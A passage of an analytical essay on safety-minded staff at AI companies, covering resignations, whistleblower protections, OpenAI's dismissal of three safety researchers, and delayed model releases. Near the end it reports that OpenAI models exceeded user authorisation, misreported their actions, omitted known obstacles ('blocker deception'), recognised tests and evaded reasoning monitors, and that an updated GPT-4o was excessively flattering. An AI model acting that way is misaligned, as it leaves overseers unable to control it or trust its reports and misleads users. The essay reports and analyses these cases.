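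A simpler explanation for the shelved OpenAI model is that it had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests. A company in the middle of a safety scandal had good reason to hold it back even if no one had resigned. Coxon may have made a release more embarrassing, but no public evidence suggests that this was the deciding factor.

Coxon may have had an effect even if other causes were sufficient. One of several pressures can bring a decision forward by a month without being necessary for it, and an effect like that is almost impossible to see from outside. The record supports a large effect on public attention and a probable one on discussions among staff, but it doesn't show that he changed what any company built or what any law required.

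David Robinson's essay about OpenAI came out on 3 October, after OpenAI had shelved the model and ended its September pause, so it cannot have caused either. OpenAI replied publicly, which shows that it noticed the criticism but not that it changed its conduct.

### What the leavers did next, and what their employers lost

The loss of Coxon's work probably had little effect on Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and the company could presumably hire another pre-training researcher. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model, the kind of work Coxon had done, for two months. It cited alignment and security, not a shortage of staff, and a large company would be unlikely to delay its most important project because one recent recruit had left.

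OpenAI probably lost more in 2024, because Leike and Sutskever were much harder to replace, but it kept releasing more capable models. The people who left had mostly worked on safety, so their absence would be more likely to affect the quality of OpenAI's safety research than the speed of its releases. There is no good public measure of that quality.

Some people who resigned became influential elsewhere, as Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for more capable AI, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to work more independently and publish more freely. OpenAI disbanded his team. He later founded an organisation that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Hajdari reports that Coxon left the industry.

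Others who left kept developing advanced AI. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is safe superintelligence. Anthropic's founders had similarly left OpenAI to start their company in 2021. An objector who founds a competitor may affect AI development far more than one who leaves the field, though perhaps for the worse. Amodei argues that a careful company makes its rivals more careful, because they have to compete with it for staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it also makes them move faster. Both effects could be real, and the net result depends on which is stronger.

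### People who left quietly

Most departures attract no attention. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, left without a public quarrel in 2024 to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. He may have had no objection to OpenAI, or he may have thought the new job more useful, and his move alone doesn't show which.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message, he told colleagues that his team was finding it hard to do honest research while also acting as the company's advocate. The public learned of this only three months later, when Wired reported it. By then he had joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI denied that it was suppressing unwelcome findings and said it had widened the scope of its economic research. No change is known to have resulted from his message, though some colleagues may have taken it seriously.

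A person who leaves quietly can still tell the employer why, and Amodei thinks giving a reason works well when people turn down jobs. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they rejected. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, explaining a refusal could do more than declining silently, and it would take the candidate almost no effort. But he names neither the companies nor the practices, and his account makes Anthropic look good. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about why people turn them down.

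Some people who left quietly may have persuaded an executive in a final conversation, and many probably changed nothing. Companies could publish how many departing employees mention safety in their exit interviews. The count would be imperfect, since people who want a good reference may not be frank, but a sudden rise would be worth knowing about even if nobody had spoken publicly.

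## AI whistleblowing under the law and company rules

Some people who left OpenAI in early 2024 wanted to warn the public about AI but found that the law gave them little protection if they did. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven signers were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of the OpenAI signers withheld their names.

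The signers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about the dangers, and that whistleblower laws would not help. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the things the signers feared were legal. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so an engineer who told a regulator about a dangerous but legal model could lose her job and have no claim against the company.

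The signers asked the companies for four promises, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints in full. They wanted companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff discuss risks openly if they protected trade secrets. The fourth promise, and the hardest to accept, was not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The employee would judge whether they had failed, and a company might reasonably fear that she would think so whenever it disagreed with her.

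Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. That made it hard for readers to know whether to believe them, although the signers could hardly have given more without breaking the agreements they were complaining about. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline meets only part of the signers' request for an anonymous channel, because the reports stay inside the company.

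California and the EU have since added some of the missing legal protection. The letter may have helped in California, but when it appeared, state legislators were already considering whistleblower protection for AI employees in SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. The EU had given final approval to its AI Act two weeks before the letter.

### What the law protects

| Rules | Who can use them | What they can report | To whom | What the law offers after retaliation |
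|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger, even a legal one | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees, and a state penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A public authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Similar remedies |
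| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a working connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to justify a dismissal |
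| US securities law | Anyone with information | Breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors | The SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay, and separately a possible reward |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main innovation is to protect some reports about legal activity. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological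 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people does not qualify, whereas New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to one person. A cyberattack of any size doesn't qualify if a human ordered the model to carry it out. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to hundreds of distressed people, one at a time, probably wouldn't qualify either. This part of the law therefore offers little protection to employees who object to surveillance or to harm to current users.

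The law protects only a "covered employee", which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by losing control of a model. LawAI thinks a court might take this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. People in these jobs are well placed to judge a danger, so their reports should be better informed. But the fraud studies found that employees often discover misconduct by accident while doing other work, and an employee who cannot tell whether the law covers her may say nothing. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.

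Every employee in California can report a breach of the law, and SB 53 has made more conduct illegal. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must not make materially false statements about those risks, and it must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an employee finds that her company has broken a safety promise in its framework, she may now be able to report it as a breach of the law, which she could not do before. But the company writes its own framework, so it can limit what staff can report by promising less. If it weakens the framework later, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

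The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more. A researcher who earned $500,000 a year and was out of work for a year could claim $500,000 in lost pay, plus legal fees. SB 53 also makes such a case easier to win, because once a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

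The law does less to ensure that anyone acts on a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Either office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't request a copy. A covered employee could therefore follow the rules and keep her job, and the company could still go ahead with its plan.

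Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to the board. The summaries make it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her concern. Someone who honestly reports a weakly supported concern might therefore have no claim if her identity gets out and the company retaliates.

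Other states could fill some of the gaps, but the Trump administration has opposed at least one attempt. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue. A state House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

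### The federal bill, the EU and the SEC

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current employees, former employees and contractors, and it has no 50-victim threshold. Employees could report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, which comes close to what the "Right to Warn" signers wanted. They would have six years to file a claim but would receive no reward under the bill, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

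In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its supporters will have to introduce it again unless both houses pass it by early January 2027. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls on Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them. A broader bill would help more people, but it could attract more opposition, and employees have no federal protection of this kind while they wait.

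The AI Act extended the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report directly to a national authority or to the EU's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to think the breach puts the public in imminent danger. SB 53 offers no comparable protection to someone who talks to a newspaper. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks this would matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

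The directive protects only reports of breaches, so in principle it has the gap that the 13 signers described. The AI Act narrows that gap by requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The duty is new, so lawyers still know little about how authorities and courts will interpret it.

Under American securities law, the oldest of these routes, a company may have misled investors if it tells them it tests its models thoroughly when it doesn't. The law covers private companies as well as listed ones. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties, it can pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money. The SEC's programme protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the SEC before the retaliation happens, so it doesn't protect an employee of a private company who tells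 only her manager.

SEC rules also forbid companies from using contracts to stop people reporting possible securities violations. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with its staff broke these rules. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

### An engineer who discovers a skipped test

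Suppose that a week before a launch, an engineer on a product team at a large frontier AI company in San Francisco learns that her colleagues skipped a safety test of whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She wants to report this without losing her job.

Under SB 53 she is probably not a covered employee, because assessing this risk isn't part of her work. She therefore can't rely on the protection for reports of catastrophic danger, even though the danger itself qualifies. Her protection depends on what the company has published. If the company promises in its framework to run this test before every launch, or tells the public that it ran the test, she can report a breach of the law to the attorney general or to a manager. If it commits only to testing where appropriate, she may have nothing to report. A colleague on the safety team who learned the same fact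 would be better protected than she is, and a contractor would be less protected.

If the federal bill were law, it would cover both the engineer and the contractor. She would still need to reasonably believe that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A skipped test doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so the company would probably argue that she had reported a gap in its paperwork. Her case would be much stronger if an earlier model had nearly failed the same test.

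The EU rules would help her more if she worked in Dublin. The AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, so skipping the test might be a breach. She could report it to the AI Office without telling her employer first. She could still send a report from San Francisco, and the AI Office could investigate a model that the company sells in Europe. But she probably could not use European law to get her job back from an American employer.

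The SEC could help her only if the company had misled investors, for instance by describing the test in documents for a share sale. An engineer on a product team may never see those documents. Within a week, she would have to find a lawyer who could compare them with what she knew.

### What companies promise their own staff

Most employees report a problem inside the company first, so company rules matter to more people than these laws do. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees can read an unpublished policy, but outsiders can't check whether it contains exceptions or whether the company follows it. From 2024, Anthropic's Responsible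 Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, allowed staff to report possible breaches of it anonymously.

A published policy does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention those warnings.

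If this account is right, the two employees identified a real weakness before it caused harm and told people with the power to fix it. The letter doesn't say that anyone punished them. Protection against retaliation would not have helped them, because they lacked anyone obliged to answer. They might have gone to California's attorney general, but they would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. Before any agent had escaped, it would have been hard to show that poor monitoring during a test met that standard.

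There is little evidence on how often AI company employees blow the whistle. California's SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymized yearly summaries of what covered employees report, but the first is not due until 2027. The public evidence on whether staff trust their companies' internal reporting channels is mostly anecdotal. An outside body would have to run any useful survey, since employees who distrust their company are unlikely to say so in a survey it runs.

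### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had helped lead a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve the written reasoning many models produce before they answer, which people can read to see what a model is planning. In summer 2026, the three raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

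Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for Redwood and METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

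On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, asked to see their personal phones, and examined their messages with Greenblatt. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers deny being the source and say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

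OpenAI says it dismissed the three employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter they published". They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

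The fired researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries the NPR report, Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he got no details and nothing in writing. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she once needed access to that inbox for work, had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what was.

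In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, who received it, or which of the three did what. It also did not say whether it had found the source of the leak. OpenAI has reasons for some of this silence, since it can't describe a secret in public without revealing it, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Those reasons don't explain why it would not give Korbak a written account of his own conduct, though lawyers may have advised against one in case he sued.

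OpenAI also had grounds to worry about leaks in general. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man accused of bugging the company's meetings had been arrested a few weeks earlier. Model architectures are among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff much the same access as its own, it still told employees not to discuss architectures with them. A company can therefore want outside scrutiny and still dismiss someone for giving evaluators information it hadn't agreed to share. Koch and his co-writers find the timing damning because OpenAI had promised in the White House accord two days before to work with outside evaluators. The dismissals look less contradictory if OpenAI's claims are true, but the public can't check them.

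SB 53 would probably not protect the conduct OpenAI seems to object to. The three people OpenAI dismissed were probably covered employees, so the law might have protected their internal warnings if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. If those warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood, because they are not public authorities or managers. This is true even if the danger is extremely grave or the company has invited them in.

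### Earlier disputes of the same kind

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and says it was harmless. He also says he had earlier written a memo about the danger of foreign spies stealing OpenAI's secrets, and had received a formal warning for giving it to the board after a serious security incident. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner claimed that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

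If someone at OpenAI did say this, it is strong evidence of retaliation because it directly connects the punishment to the disclosure. The claim relies on Aschenbrenner's account. Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that he had seen no denial, but the next month OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. Both the leak and the memo could have contributed.

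Sayidali and colleagues describe another dispute, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. An outsider would find it equally hard to prove that it wasn't. People who object often do so repeatedly, so a dismissal for any reason is likely to come soon after an objection, and the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation.

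### Whether other staff now keep quiet

The three researchers say their dismissals have frightened former colleagues. Korbak told the Journal that people at OpenAI had said they were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. The fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss the three, because the remaining staff don't know what they did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it. Employees whose jobs include talking to evaluators would have the most to worry about. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for such conversations, which would also help OpenAI protect its secrets.

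But his evidence is second-hand, and dismissed employees are more likely to hear from colleagues who sympathise with them. OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Its research leaders agreed with the main recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including keeping models' reasoning readable and working with outside assessors. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with outside assessors. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

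In November more than two dozen people told Axios about internal worries at OpenAI and Anthropic, so some staff are still willing to speak. But they spoke anonymously and to a journalist, as people might if they no longer felt safe using approved channels. The numbers of internal safety reports and of staff contacts with evaluators, before and after 1 October, would be better evidence. Even those figures would need careful interpretation, because the summer's incidents gave employees more to report over the same period. A fall at OpenAI with no similar fall at Anthropic would be hard to explain without the dismissals.

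In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised concerns or spoke to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November but could not compel a reply while their party was in the minority. In January Democrats will take control of the House committees, which can issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The committees could use that investigation to obtain the records behind the dismissals.

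## Safety work inside AI companies

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been doing safety work at a company whose plans worried them. Many people take such jobs because they fear AI. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, believes AI could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him saying he works at Anthropic in the hope of making this less likely. A researcher who shares his fear has to weigh the harm she could prevent by working at an AI company against what she would contribute to the company.

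### What she gains and what the company gains

A safety researcher inside an AI company mainly gains access. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. An insider can study these models with more computing power than outsiders have, and she may work beside the people who trained them. She may also help design the tests a model has to pass before release. If executives are about to make a bad decision, she can object with facts that an outsider would not have.

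Some of this work should be useful even at a careless company. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the company is, but would not say the same of a job in the company's communications department.

When an objector does safety work at an AI company, the company gains her labour, and some safety work improves its products and so speeds the company up. The company also gains credibility, because legislators, customers and recruits are more likely to trust a company that employs well-known safety researchers. The researchers don't control how executives use that trust, so an objector who stays for years may help the company resist rules she supports.

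Her own judgement may also become biased, because her friends will be colleagues who believe in the company and much of her pay may be in its shares. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours published its review of these jobs in June 2023 and substantially rewrote it in August 2024. The review draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts. For the first survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. The 11 who replied disagreed with each other.

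One respondent argued that a single worried person adds almost nothing to capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by only 0.017 percent. The respondent thought that what she learned and her later influence on the field would probably be worth more. But most of those authors did not work on frontier models, and an engineer on a team of 50 that trains one does a much larger share of the work that matters. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely reject the argument, but it is wary because people could use it to justify unethical acts.

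80,000 Hours later ran two more surveys, but the review doesn't give their results, so readers can't tell how many of the experts hold each view or whether opinions changed between surveys. The answers are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

| | June 2023 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with high potential to reduce risk | Many | Some |
| Jobs that advance capabilities | Probably harmful overall, but many, especially junior ones, may do no harm | Avoid work whose main effect is to speed up powerful AI, with some exceptions |
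| Shaping the company from inside | An advantage of the job | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
| Which company to choose | No recommendation | Specific concerns about OpenAI, and a cited ranking with Anthropic first |
| Overall verdict | It's complicated | It's complicated |

80,000 Hours kept the same verdict when it rewrote its 2023 advice, but the new version is more cautious. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had found that the 2023 version gave too little help in choosing between companies, and urged the organisation to be more opinionated. The rewrite discusses three events that preceded it: the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal, the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team and the scandal over the company's exit agreements. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because a company that offers someone a job probably expects her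 to do it better than the next candidate.

Much of 80,000 Hours' current comparison of AI companies describes 2024, so it misses the events that would matter most to someone deciding in late 2026. The organisation also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount the favourable comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI a little and look for other evidence, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

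80,000 Hours recommends judging a company more by costly actions, such as large spending, than by its statements. It advises people who join to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit. In 2023 it suggested saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months.

### Who changes whom

People who work on AI safety have argued on their forums for years about whether safety staff change a company or are changed by it. In a January 2025 post, *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company that is rushing and mostly ignores the danger of misaligned AI, but employs about ten people who take it seriously. He thought they could still collect evidence of danger and put in place safeguards that take little effort, but they would have little power to insist, so they would have to choose measures that hardly inconvenienced their colleagues. If he is right, it is worth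 having a few such people join even a bad company, though they would be unlikely to stop a launch.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 even though he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Critics worry that people who join despite such doubts improve the company's reputation and gradually adopt its view of what is acceptable.

Marks's experience suggests that the simplest version of that worry, in which safety staff stop believing in the danger, is wrong. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This is one person's impression, and people who fear AI may get promoted faster at a company like Anthropic, but it fits what Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon reported about their colleagues.

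Working at an AI company may instead change what people think the danger justifies. Marks says developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. Someone who believes they are in such a race can be terrified of AI and still work hard to build it first. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

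Shaya Zarkesh describes going through this change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which he wrote about three months after leaving Anthropic. He says he already doubted the company's effect on the world while he worked there, but didn't see how much his reasoning was serving his wishes until he left. Since leaving, he had spoken to hundreds of people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations may have corrected a bias or given him a new one.

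Memories of people who stayed or left can't settle whether working at an AI company changes their views on AI's dangers and when they would quit, because both groups have a choice to defend. An outside researcher could ask people with job offers from these companies to write down how dangerous they think AI is and what would make them quit, then ask again two years later and compare those who joined with those who declined. If only those who joined had relaxed their conditions for quitting, the job would be the most likely reason.

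### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name the evaluations. The model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, and it did not always describe its actions accurately.

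Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. This improvement may be connected to the fault, because a model that persists through obstacles will sometimes treat a limit as another obstacle. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

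This is good evidence that internal tests can change a release. OpenAI had a product and a target month, and its annual developer conference was a day away. Without the tests, it would presumably have launched the model and left customers to find the faults. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for its decision, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, especially after a summer of break-ins. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if a model had a dangerous fault that customers would never notice.

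OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. The new model was not clearly safer. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it scored much like the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception".

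OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores mean the company is losing ground, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If so, safety staff will find it harder to stop the next bad release, because they relied on such tests to stop this one.

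A company can hold back a release and still use the model itself. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, and the company kept refining the model underlying GPT-6.1. A researcher who fears loss of control may worry more about what models do inside the company than about how customers use them.

### Earlier delays

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November. By then two researchers had published their own replication. The staged release gave people time to look for misuse, but it couldn't stop others from building a similar model within months.

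Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it didn't want to set off an AI race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started the race, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the race by a few months, but Anthropic probably lost a chance to be first. Four years later, it kept its Mythos models from general release for several months while it improved their safeguards.

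The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 affects training, which happens much earlier than release. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* puts it at six weeks or more. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. For someone worried about capabilities, this is better than 100 resignations, because the people who leave capabilities work also take up safety work. The delay also made the transfer less disruptive, since some of them would otherwise have been preparing a training run that was now on hold. The transfer could be temporary, so outsiders will learn more from how many are still doing safety work after January than from how many moved.

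### When safety staff could not hold the company to its word

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good and users in trials seemed to like it. It withdrew the update within days and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a year and a half later is consistent with that promise, so the testers of 2025 may have had some influence, though only after users' experience had confirmed their concerns.

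The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team could complain that the team never got the computing power it was promised, but they could not make executives provide it. Safety staff who need to run large experiments depend on the same executives who decide how much to spend on the next product.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

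This argument is reasonable, but it could equally have been made in 2023, and a pledge to pause only matters when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge as competition intensified, before the pledge had ever required it to pause. Zarkesh counts this among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. He also mentions zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models. Ending this arrangement would have made misuse easier to investigate, and Anthropic decided to end it but then reversed the decision.

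The pledge may still have done some good while it lasted. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote similar frameworks within the following year. Anthropic still slowed down without the pledge, delaying its next model nine months after dropping it. But employees lost a written standard. A safety researcher who thinks the company is going too fast now has to persuade executives that a pause is a good idea, whereas in 2025 she could cite the company's own policy and ask whether it had met the conditions for a pause.

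### How human feedback made models safer and easier to sell

Some critics think safety researchers have sped up AI more than they have made it safe. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing down exactly what makes a good backflip is hard, so a person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each. The researchers wanted a way to give AI goals that people can recognise but can't define. Two of the researchers were Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Dario Amodei.

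A language model fresh from pre-training has learned only to continue a text. If someone types a question, it may reply with five more questions, because questions often come in lists. OpenAI used three steps to turn such a model into an assistant:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to give every answer a score, r.
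3. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its scores rise. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from what it learned in step 1, because otherwise it might find nonsense that happens to score well.

In step 2, the training makes the difference between two scores predict which answer people prefer:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

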